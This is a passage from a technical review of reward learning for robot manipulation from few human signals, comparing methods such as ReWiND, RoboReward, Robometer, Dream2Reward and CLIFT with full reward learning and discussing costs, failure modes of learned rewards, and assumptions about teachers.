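| Target progress | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score from counting frames | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

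A network that only counted frames would fit the original demonstration perfectly. On the rewound video, its last three scores would be too high by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, adding 0.56 to the squared error. To reduce this error, the network has to use what the images show. The researchers mark the position of only the first frame, because a network given every frame's position could predict progress from that alone.

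ReWiND's reward model is a small network on top of image and text encoders with fixed weights. It learns from about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks on the target robot, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many robots. A new task needs only an instruction. The robot starts with a policy trained on the same demonstrations and practises with predicted progress as its reward. A person still watches and marks each success, which adds a bonus to the reward and ends the attempt.

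On eight new Meta-World tasks, ReWiND reached 79% success after 100,000 steps, averaged over the middle half of the results. The best alternative reward model reached about 40%. With the success bonus alone, the policy's success rate stayed near zero, so the gains came from the progress scores. On a pair of real Koch arms, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while the alternative went from 8% to 10%.

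Rewinding covers a narrow range of failures. Every frame comes from a successful demonstration, so a rewound video can't show the robot grasping the wrong cup or spilling its contents.

### Changing the instruction and cutting the ending

RoboReward creates examples of failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, language models propose instructions that the video satisfies only partly or not at all. The video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, but none on "clean the pot on the stove". RoboReward also cuts videos short while keeping the original instruction. A vision-language model then checks the new examples and discards those whose score doesn't fit.

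RoboReward scores each attempt once, at the end, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for a task completed in every respect, whereas ReWiND scores every frame. Lee and colleagues chose five levels after a simulated experiment in which policies trained on learned progress scores improved almost as fast as policies trained on the true success signal. A learned yes-or-no label worked much less well.

They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored examples. Without the altered instructions and shortened videos, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. Restoring only the altered instructions reduced it to 1.08. But on RoboArena, a set of real successes and failures by robot policies that people had scored, all three versions of the smaller model had an error of about 0.8.

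Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from one type of robot, cover too little for the model to generalise. They may be right, but relabelling and clipping also produced the failures in the rest of the test, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of training on more robots from the effect of training on artificial failures.

### Comparing whole attempts

Real failures are hard to score frame by frame. If a robot lifts a marker, drops it and knocks it off the table, there is no obvious number for its progress at each moment, but a successful demonstration clearly went better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train a reward model on failures that nobody has scored.

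The Robometer model has separate outputs that predict progress at each frame, the probability of success, and which of two videos better fits the instruction. The training algorithm builds the comparisons without new human labels. It can pair a demonstration with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task, a video of the requested task with a video of another task, or a demonstration with its rewound version.

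During practice, the robot's reward comes from the progress and success outputs, not the comparison output. Those two outputs still benefit from the comparisons because all three share a network. Few-shot preference learning instead fits the reward itself to the teacher's answers.

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. They tested it on 976 recordings from three institutions, covering six types of body, three of which were not in the training data. Kendall's coefficient measures how well a model ranks failed, partial and successful attempts. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

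| Training | Correlation between score and time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column hardly changes, while the ranking score doubles. A model can therefore follow progress in successful videos very well and still be poor at recognising failures. The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the ranking. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for more of its lead than its training method does.

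### Checking whether the robot moved as it should

A progress score can stay high after something goes wrong. For example, a robot that drops a cucumber just above the plate still looks nearly finished. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the robot's latest movement, rather than how far along the task it appears to be, and learns to do this only from recordings of successful attempts.

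An image encoder turns each frame into a code. From the instruction and the recent frames, a network predicts how the code would change over the next half second if the task were going well. The reward compares this with the actual change. With the published settings, it reduces to

$$r = c\,m - 0.3\,(1-m)$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual changes, and $m$ is the size of the smaller change divided by the size of the larger one. A movement that matches the prediction scores 1. A movement in the right direction that goes half or twice as far as predicted has an $m$ of 0.5 and scores 0.35. A stalled robot has an $m$ near 0 and scores about −0.3, and a movement of the right size in the opposite direction scores −1.

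In recordings of stalled grasps and of a robot struggling with a paper bag, this score dropped when the object stopped moving as expected, while other models' progress scores often stayed high. The score rose again after a robot recovered from a missed grasp.

On 400 real-robot recordings, Dream2Reward scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, and Robometer did so 93% of the time. This test may be easier than it looks, because people controlled the robot in 200 of the 234 successes, while every failure came from a trained policy. A reward that simply gave higher scores to human-controlled movements than to the policy's would also have done well.

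### How accurately models judge videos

To compare existing models, Lee and colleagues had 22 vision-language models use a five-point scale to score 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. People had checked the correct score for each recording. The table gives the average error, in points, for some of these models. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

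| Model | Whole test | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The larger RoboReward model is the Qwen3-VL model in the table with extra training, which reduced its error by 0.23 on the whole test but by only 0.08 on RoboArena, where the failures are real. Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one and 1.37 on another, so a model's average error is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular robot. The ranking dates from January 2026, and newer general models have come out since.

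In a simulated experiment with three tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. They conclude that accuracy on recorded videos is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be for training policies. But most of the models they compared were the same network at different stages of training, so the models probably made similar kinds of mistakes in different amounts. Policy success is easiest to predict from average error in that case.

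### How well robots learn from the scores

The table shows what happened when researchers trained policies for real robots with these rewards.

| Reward model and task | Trials per result | Before | After | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, moving a toy monkey onto a towel | 20 | 5% | 50% | Human reward 75%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 10% |
| RoboReward, opening a drawer | 20 | 10% | 80% | Human reward 90%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 45% |
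| Robometer, one-stage task | 20 | 20% | 85% | RoboReward 55% |
| Robometer, two-stage task | 20 | 20% | 70% | RoboReward 20% |
| Dream2Reward, four tabletop tasks | 200 | 17% | 34.5% | Robometer 28%, Robo-Dopamine 22.5% |

In these trials, each improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance. The differences between reward models are often less certain. With 20 trials, the difference between 85% and 55% could be chance, as could the gap between RoboReward and a human reward. Robometer's lead on the two-stage task is much clearer. Dream2Reward succeeded 69 times in 200 and Robometer 56 times. That difference could also be chance, although Dream2Reward led on all four tasks.

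A sentence may be enough to specify the reward, but the robot's movements still came from large amounts of earlier data or from demonstrations of the task. In the RoboReward and Robometer experiments, the robot started with a policy pretrained on many tasks. The learning algorithm kept that policy's weights fixed and changed only its random noise input, which selects among the movements the policy can produce. For Dream2Reward, each task had 50 human demonstrations and 50 attempts by an existing policy. The reward model scored all these recordings, and a second network learned from the scores how to steer the policy.

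Robometer was also used to detect when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to put the objects back. Errors do more harm in this setup. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and led the learning algorithm to reinforce the mistake.

Dream2Reward's simulated experiments show a similar problem in Robo-Dopamine, an earlier general reward model that scores progress. In a task where the robot closes a microwave, the researchers took the 20% of saved policies that each reward model scored highest. Dream2Reward's top policies succeeded every time, while Robo-Dopamine's succeeded 0.5% of the time.

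### A hundred comparisons and twelve sets of scores

A general model can follow a task's progress but miss what a particular user cares about, such as a gentle grasp. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses human comparisons to correct this. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to pack a box, insert a bottle into a cup carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other.

One expert watched 100 pairs of attempts side by side and chose the better one in each pair, considering smoothness and safe contact as well as success. The attempts came from human operators and from the robot's initial policy. GPT-5.5 then produced 12 different sets of frame-by-frame scores for each attempt. The algorithm kept one set per attempt, selecting the sets whose totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible.

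Suppose the expert preferred attempt A to attempt B. If one set of scores for A totals 60 and another totals 72, while a set for B totals 65, the algorithm can keep B's 65 with A's 72 but not with A's 60. The researchers then trained a smaller vision-language model on the selected scores from about 200 attempts, and this single model provided the reward for all three tasks.

The comparisons therefore serve a different purpose from those in few-shot preference learning. They rule out some of the scores a general model has already produced, so 100 answers can influence thousands of frame-by-frame scores. But each answer gives little guidance about which of the remaining scores to keep, because a pair of attempts with 12 sets of scores each has 144 combinations, and many of them may agree with the expert equally well. Most of the details still come from the general model. For each task, a person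 also has to list the milestones and serious failures that GPT-5.5 uses for scoring.

The robot's policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, is a closed model that outside users can train only by submitting examples. Chen and colleagues therefore turned the rewards into labels. They compared each short piece of movement with others that began in similar-looking situations, labelled the best 30% as positive and the rest as negative, and retrained the policy on all of them. At run time, the policy receives the positive label as an input. The researchers repeated this cycle twice, with 100 attempts per task each time.

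| Task | Demonstrations only | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 93% | 100% |
| Inserting a bottle | 70% | 98% |
| Passing a plate | 53% | 96% |

Each result comes from 100 trials. When the researchers kept only the 30% of attempts with the highest total reward, the plate task reached about 84%. Good movements within failed attempts therefore seem to have helped. The policy also learned to retry a failed insertion, which never happened in the demonstrations.

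These gains come from the whole system, including two hours of demonstrations per task and several hundred practice attempts. The main results compare the system with the policy trained on demonstrations alone. They don't compare the selected scores with GPT-5.5's unselected ones, so it's unclear from them how much the 100 comparisons contributed.

### When success and mistakes rise together

FLO's policies found rope shapes that its classifier wrongly accepted. A much larger reward model can have the same weakness. *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a 2026 paper on improving the prompts of reward models, trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using scores from a vision-language model that had no extra training. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model scored many failures as successes, and the policy learned to produce those failures.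 The paper proposes using demonstrations to improve the model's prompt, so a teacher can correct the reward without changing the model's weights.

That failure is easy to detect because the success rate never rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to notice. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the same initial policy with different rewards and counted how often it opened the wrong drawer and failed the task. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 test scenes. The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and made the wrong-drawer mistake 14.1% of the time.

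| Reward during training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's true completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The usual accuracy test would still look good, because a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and these were easy to recognise and raised the average. Someone who tracked only the success rate would also conclude that training with Robometer had worked.

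Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for the best policy when training penalises moving too far from the initial one:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\exp\big(r(\tau)/\alpha\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the policy opens the right drawer 17% of the time, the wrong one 14% of the time and neither 69% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and made-up scores, the formula gives the following results.

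| Outcome | Before | Score | After | After, if the wrong drawer also scored 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 23% | 11% |
| Neither | 69% | 0.10 | 46% | 53% |

During training, the policy opens the wrong drawer more often, even though the reward model scores this lower than opening the right one. This happens because most of the attempts it replaces achieve nothing and score even lower. A policy can therefore still learn mistakes from a reward model that ranks them below successes.

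Before training with a reward model, researchers can collect attempts by the initial policy and check whether a type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this test on a stacking task with three arrangements of blocks and correctly predicted which one would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69%. The test's predictions held in all nine studies where they tried it. However, someone has to think of the failure and be able to recognise it in the recordings.

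The mistaken reward comes from movement of an object that the instruction doesn't name, so they correct it by rendering the video again with all such objects in their starting positions. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new video shows that drawer unmoved, so the attempt earns little reward. Training on the corrected reward raised success by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

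The difference persisted when the researchers ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition.

| Training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered videos | 18.3% | 10.8% |

This is strong evidence that the mistakes transfer to a real robot and that the correction removes most of them. But all the training took place in simulation, where it is easy to put an object back and render the scene again. A robot learning on a real table would need an accurate digital copy of the table to do the same.

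### Hidden contact and the wording of the task

Reward models that use only camera images can also miss events that the camera doesn't show clearly. ReWiND gave a low score to a successful demonstration in which two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate. The paper attributes this to a camera angle that partly hid the sponge and a lack of two-armed recordings in the public data. More recordings could help with unfamiliar movements, but they can't reveal a contact that the gripper hides from the camera. Dream2Reward detects some lost contacts indirectly, because an object that has slipped stops moving with the hand.

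*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models can give contradictory scores to the same recording when someone paraphrases the task. A teacher who writes "shut the door" instead of "close the door" could unknowingly train the robot with a different reward.

ReWiND's training includes five to ten alternative instructions for each task, written by a language model. In a test with four wordings per task, the average correlation between its scores and the correct order of frames was 0.74, compared with 0.52 without the alternative instructions. These instructions are easy to add, but they only help with differences in wording that leave the meaning unchanged, so they don't help the model distinguish "middle drawer" from "upper drawer".

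### Making scores agree with comparisons

Reward models can contradict themselves as well. A model may score one attempt 4 and another 3, but rank the second higher when comparing them directly. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in 20.15% of the comparisons in their training data, where GPT-5 mini had supplied both the scores and the comparisons. The comparisons agreed with people's judgments better than the scores did, so they kept the comparisons and edited the scores.

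Suppose the comparisons rank three attempts from worst to best as A, B and C, but their scores are 2, 4 and 3. B and C are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both scores with their average, 3.5, and rounds it up to 4. The new scores are 2, 4 and 4. Before rounding, this is the smallest change that removes every reversal, though it does so partly by creating ties. The researchers prove that if the comparisons are correct, the edit brings the scores closer to the true scores before rounding.

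The model trained on this data also learned to score and compare answers to questions about the videos. The table compares versions with 4 billion parameters. The overall result combines the accuracy of scores and comparisons, and consistency measures how often the scores agree with the comparisons.

| Model | Overall result | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 67.83 | 57.26% |
| Trained on the new labels without editing | 77.09 | 64.81% |
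| TrustRoboReward | 77.96 | 71.90% |

Almost all of the overall improvement comes from the additional labels, since the unedited version is less than a point behind. RoboReward's training also contained no comparisons, which make up half of the overall result. Editing, together with further training on the corrected scores, mainly improves consistency. On progress scoring alone, the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward still did slightly better than the TrustRoboReward model of the same size, scoring 77.95 against 75.59.

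Consistency removes one source of noise, but a model can be consistently wrong about which drawer the robot should open. The evidence that the correction helps in training is also indirect, because it comes from generated videos whose movements no robot had to carry out. Wang and colleagues used the two 4-billion-parameter models to guide a system that generates videos of robot tasks from a starting image. Three people compared 68 pairs of the resulting videos, and TrustRoboReward won about 69% of the pairs.

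## What is saved and what is given up against full reward learning

Full reward learning means learning a task's reward function from human data for that task alone. Few-shot methods try to avoid collecting so much data for each task, so their value depends on how much full reward learning needs.

### What one task costs on its own

The usual reference point is the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, who trained reward networks from scratch for eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People compared clips while the policy practised. Each robot task took 700 comparisons, or 35 to 58 minutes of work at three to five seconds per comparison. Each game took 5,500 comparisons. Human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours.

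With 700 answers, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward on every robot task, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as a program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On a four-legged walking task they did better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. The human results come from one run per task, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks.

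The method also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, five hours of labour at the US minimum wage would cost about $36 and a day of computing $25. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would soon bring little benefit. That holds in a simulator, where practice needs no supervision, but with a real robot someone usually has to put the objects back after each attempt.

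Torne and colleagues recently showed how much data this can take on a real robot arm. They collected new human data for every task, but their reward model and policy both started from pretrained networks, so this is not a pure case of full reward learning. Setting a table took 100 demonstrations and 270 robot attempts, and folding shorts took 138 demonstrations and 130 attempts, in addition to the comparisons.

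*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a less demanding procedure, tested on five real tasks ranging from pressing to assembly. Each task needs 20 demonstrations and an average of 63 minutes of training, and a person sometimes takes over during the training. *PAWS* (2026) used 500 human comparisons per task, split among ten people, to teach a simulated robot to press a button and open a door. This is close to the 700 comparisons used in 2017, though the tasks differ.

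### Six ways to ask for less

The table compares the six few-shot cases with full reward learning.

| Case | Human signals for the new task | Data from prior tasks | Robot practice after the signal | What remains to inspect or reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal classifier (Xie and colleagues) | 5 pictures of success | 8,540 labels from 122 tasks | None on the real arm, which used a planner; reinforcement learning in simulation | A goal classifier |
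| Reward from demonstrations (MandRIL) | 5 demonstrations | 1,004 simulated tasks | None if the environment's rules are known | A reward function |
| Reward from comparisons (Hejna and Sadigh) | 36 to 100 from people, up to 2,500 from a program | 1.5 million comparisons, labelled by a program | Reinforcement learning, during and after the answers | A reward function |
| Skills (SkiP) | 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most tasks | 1,202 recordings, 120 of them labelled | About 100,000 steps for every 128 comparisons | Skills and a reward over them |
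| Demonstration prompt (BPP) | 1 demonstration | 10,000 demonstrations of 2,000 figures | None | Nothing separate from the policy |
| Reward model trained once (Liang and colleagues) | A written instruction | More than a million recordings | Up to 45 minutes on a real arm for a one-stage task | A reward model for many tasks |
| Full reward learning (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 comparisons | None | Reinforcement learning, during and after the answers | A reward function |

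Most of these methods reduce the number of signals the teacher gives much more than they reduce the robot's practice. Practice can also take up the teacher's time. In Hejna and Sadigh's window-closing experiment, one person gave 64 answers for each of four policies that trained side by side. The session took about 45 minutes, or more than ten seconds per answer, because the person also had to wait for the robots to practise.

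### When the prior data pays for itself

FLO's prior data covered 122 tasks with about 70 labels each, or 8,540 labels in total. Each new task then takes five. If a separate classifier for a task would need $m$ labels, the number of new tasks $n$ at which FLO breaks even is

$$n = \frac{8540}{m - 5}$$

rounded up to a whole task. Nobody has measured $m$ for these tasks, so the first and last rows of the table are assumptions. The middle rows use what Singh and colleagues collected for their mug and bookshelf tasks, which was 80 success pictures plus 25 or 75 answers.

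| Labels for a separate classifier | Saved per new task | New tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (assumed) | 65 | 132 |
| 105 (mug) | 100 | 86 |
| 155 (bookshelf) | 150 | 57 |
| 1,000 (assumed) | 995 | 9 |

The middle rows make FLO look better than it should, because Singh and colleagues' extra answers also corrected the classifier during practice. On the other hand, the 8,540 labels cover only 5,490 different images, so if taking photographs is more work than labelling them, the break-even point falls from 132 tasks to 85 under the first assumption and from nine to six under the last.

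The calculation also assumes that the 122 prior tasks are useful only as preparation for new ones. If a company needed classifiers for those tasks anyway, and 70 labels were enough for each, it would save 65 labels on the first new task.

Few-shot preference learning has a much larger overhead of 1.5 million prior comparisons. Across the six manipulation tasks that Hejna and Sadigh tested, it saved an average of about 15,500 comparisons per task relative to PEBBLE's budget. At that rate, it would take 97 new tasks to save as many comparisons as the prior training used. People would have needed almost 1,700 hours to answer those prior comparisons at four seconds each. The method is worthwhile because a program could answer them from known rewards, or because similar data already exists.

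### What a success signal leaves out

A goal classifier scores only the result, so a robot that lowers a plate gently and one that drops it into place receive the same reward. Torne and colleagues found on their real arm that policies trained only on success and failure learned to put the plates and cutlery in the right places, but often dropped the plates.

Full reward learning can cover how the robot does a task, but only if the teacher's answers convey it. In a simulated version of the problem, policies trained on one overall comparison per pair put the objects in the right containers but often failed by dropping them from too high. Asking separately about dropping fixed much of this. The instruction to prefer upright walking had a similar effect in 2017. A teacher who provides five pictures of success has no equivalent way to ask for gentle movement.

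### A policy without an objective

A prompted policy has no score that a user could check or that the robot could raise through practice. GEN-1.5 needed about 50 demonstrations per task to do better than it did with a prompt.

A separate reward model has uses beyond training the policy. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks. Robometer's average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. The F1 score combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were correct. They also used Robometer to pick useful recordings from an unsorted collection. On average, policies trained on those recordings succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative selection.

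A reward can also help a robot do better than its teacher. In one simulated experiment by Torne and colleagues, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand one of two pegs. Some demonstrations for the left peg were fast and others slow, but those for the right peg were all slow. After learning separate scores for speed and choice of peg, the policy reached the right peg in about 253 steps, faster than any demonstration. A policy that imitated the demonstrations took about 348. A policy prompted with a slow demonstration would have no speed score to improve.

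Doing without a reward also has an advantage, because a prompted policy that doesn't practise cannot learn to exploit a faulty one. It can still misread the demonstration, as BPP did when it folded the wrong part of a sweater, but it won't reinforce the mistake through practice.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

FLO's rope policies exploited errors in a reward learned from a few signals. Optimising such a reward further can improve performance on the real task at first and then worsen it.

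Suppose 1% of a robot's possible attempts are real successes that score 0.8. Another 0.1% are failures that the reward wrongly scores at 0.9, and the rest score 0.1. The robot samples a number of attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Attempts sampled | Chance of keeping a real success | Chance of keeping a false success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 57% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
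| 10,000 | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

The chance of a real success peaks at about 72%, with roughly 240 attempts. Beyond that, a wider search mostly finds attempts that the reward scores highly by mistake. Reinforcement learning also concentrates on whatever scores highest, though it doesn't sample attempts independently like this.

Defenders of few-shot learning can reply that full reward learning has the same fault, even with more data. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all comparisons at the start of training, with essentially the same number of labels as usual. The reward network learned only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Thousands of labels didn't prevent this, because none of them covered the behaviour the policy learned afterwards.

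Whether the teacher keeps answering during practice matters as much as how many answers there are. In few-shot preference learning, the teacher continues to answer questions as the robot practices, while FLO's classifier stays fixed after five pictures. Later questions also let the teacher raise new concerns. When Torne and colleagues taught their robot to fold shorts, people at first judged mostly whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot could fold reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

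But few-shot learning adds a source of error that full reward learning doesn't have. Its prior can favour the wrong behaviour, as it did in Hejna and Sadigh's door-closing experiment.

### Comparisons under equal human effort

Five pictures, one demonstration and 500 comparisons take different amounts of work, so a fair test would give each method the same amount of human time. Hejna and Sadigh's window and door experiments come close to this for one type of signal, because the same person gave the few-shot method and PEBBLE the same number of answers, but the comparison leaves out the work of building the prior data.

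Their cheetah experiment, which tested learning from comparisons against learning from examples of success, is harder to interpret. Only the method that learned from comparisons had data from prior tasks, so its better result may come from the comparisons, that data or both.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured the teacher's workload with a standard questionnaire. Twelve people answered comparisons, and a separate group of 12 had given demonstrations by moving a robot's arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be chance with groups this small. With physical demand excluded, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Comparisons were clearly less physically demanding, but the study provides little evidence that they required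 less mental effort.

The same work tested whether a better prior helps when the number of answers is fixed. The robot starts with a few demonstrations. It keeps what they showed clearly, discards its guesses about features the teacher neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. In simulation, this prior improved the result by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. It also helped significantly when people gave ten answers per task, although the researchers told the system which features the demonstrations had neglected. The prior comes from the task's own demonstrations and a language model, so the results support using priors in general but don't test knowledge from other robot tasks.

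*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) equalised expected performance rather than effort. It compared five demonstrations with a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, choosing the numbers so that both would work about equally well with a simulated teacher. Participants rated the robot trained on the mixture as better at the task. But *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later account of the study, found no evidence that they considered it easier to train. Several participants complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

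*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared methods after the same number of physical interactions. Its own method took roughly 10 minutes, while two alternatives took more than 15 because they also had to train a policy.

On the shorts task, Torne and colleagues came closer to equal time, spending at least as long collecting overall comparisons as collecting answers about separate qualities. Asking about separate qualities still led to more successes, though the difference could be due to chance. These last three comparisons, like the workload study, cover ways to teach a single task, so they don't test whether training on prior tasks reduces total human effort.

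### Which method suits which situation

For one task, or a handful, full reward learning is usually the better choice if the user would otherwise have to collect the prior data. The case for it is weaker when the prior already exists. Liang and colleagues have published Robometer's weights, so a new user can try it on a first task without collecting its million recordings.

The new task should also resemble the tasks used for pretraining. A user can check this without collecting more answers from the teacher. They can train two reward models on the same answers, one from the pretrained weights and one from scratch, and test both on held-out answers. If the model trained from scratch predicts those answers better, pretraining is probably making the reward model worse.

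Prior knowledge and a large amount of new data can also work together. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections from 16 tasks, which raised its ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80. The general vision-language model that Robometer is built on reached only 0.10 after the same training.

The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the case for collecting more comparisons from people. A few hours of comparisons are a small burden next to an injury or a broken machine. Collection should continue throughout practice and cover the failures that matter most, whether or not the reward was first trained on earlier tasks. Relying on only five pictures is easier to justify when the worst likely result is a misplaced fork.

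A robot that must do better than its teacher needs a reward that can rank behaviour the teacher has never demonstrated, and it can learn one from comparisons. When the teacher's performance is good enough and the task is close to those the policy has already learned, prompting the policy with a demonstration avoids the need to learn a reward or practise the task.

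## What the methods assume about the teacher, the tasks and the environment

A teacher gives a robot one demonstration, which ends with a mug to the left of a plate. Suppose only two goals are possible. Under goal A, the mug may stand on any of ten spots to the left of the plate, including the demonstrated one. Under goal B, it must stand on the demonstrated spot. Both goals fit the demonstration and have equal prior probability.

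How far the demonstration should change these probabilities depends on how the teacher chose the spot. If the teacher picks at random among the successful spots, the demonstrated spot has a probability of 1/10 under goal A and 1 under goal B:

$$P(B \mid \text{demonstration}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10}} = \frac{10}{11}$$

Now suppose the mug was already standing there for some unrelated reason, and the teacher only labelled the arrangement a success. The teacher would certainly give that label under both goals, so the probability of B stays at 1/2. In either case, a second demonstration at another spot rules out B.

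The Boltzmann model makes the random-choice assumption, because its denominator includes everything else the teacher could have done. An ordinary goal classifier makes the labelling assumption, because it predicts only the label for a given picture. A meta-learned classifier such as FLO's can also learn how people chose the examples in the prior tasks. If those examples covered all the correct positions but a new teacher takes five pictures with the mug in almost the same place, the classifier may infer a narrower goal than the teacher intended.

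Real teachers also have habits. Suppose a teacher repeats the previous spot nine times out of ten and otherwise picks a successful spot at random. The table shows the probability of goal B after several demonstrations at the same spot.

| Identical demonstrations | If the robot assumes independent choices | If the robot allows for the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 91.7% |
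| 10 | More than 99.99% | 95.9% |

If the teacher has goal A in mind, a robot that assumes the teacher's choices are independent becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. An easy precaution is to ask the teacher for one more success that looks as different as possible from the first.

### A question that separates two goals

The robot could also ask whether another spot would do. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a method called BALI that decides when such a question is worth the interruption. Their robot helps a person cook. A language model lists dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and gives each one a score. The robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs, $H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, which is highest when all the goals are equally likely. It asks a question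 if

$$H > C\,\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of plausible goals and $C$ is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

BALI chooses a question by estimating how much entropy would remain after each possible answer. If the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a fruit parfait, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled will distinguish the two, while asking whether it should contain fruit may not. Ghose and colleagues report that BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with in cooking tasks, which were mostly simulated.

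Under the same rule, a wrong assumption about the teacher can also mean that the robot rarely asks the question that could correct its mistake. With two equally likely goals for the mug, the robot asks whenever $C$ is below 1. If it assumes the teacher chose at random, one demonstration lowers that threshold to 0.44, and a second identical one lowers it to 0.08. BALI also can't ask about a goal that its language model never listed, so a teacher should have a way to answer "neither".

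### Behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the teacher succeeded. If the teacher meant to put the mug on the right but made a mistake, the demonstration is misleading. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can reveal which actions were mistakes without further assumptions.

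A person can be modelled as a reward function $R$, which represents what they want, and a planner $p$, the process that turns $R$ into behaviour, with all its biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. If a teacher always puts the mug on the left, the observer therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether the teacher wants it there.

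| What the teacher wants | How the teacher acts on it |
|---|---|
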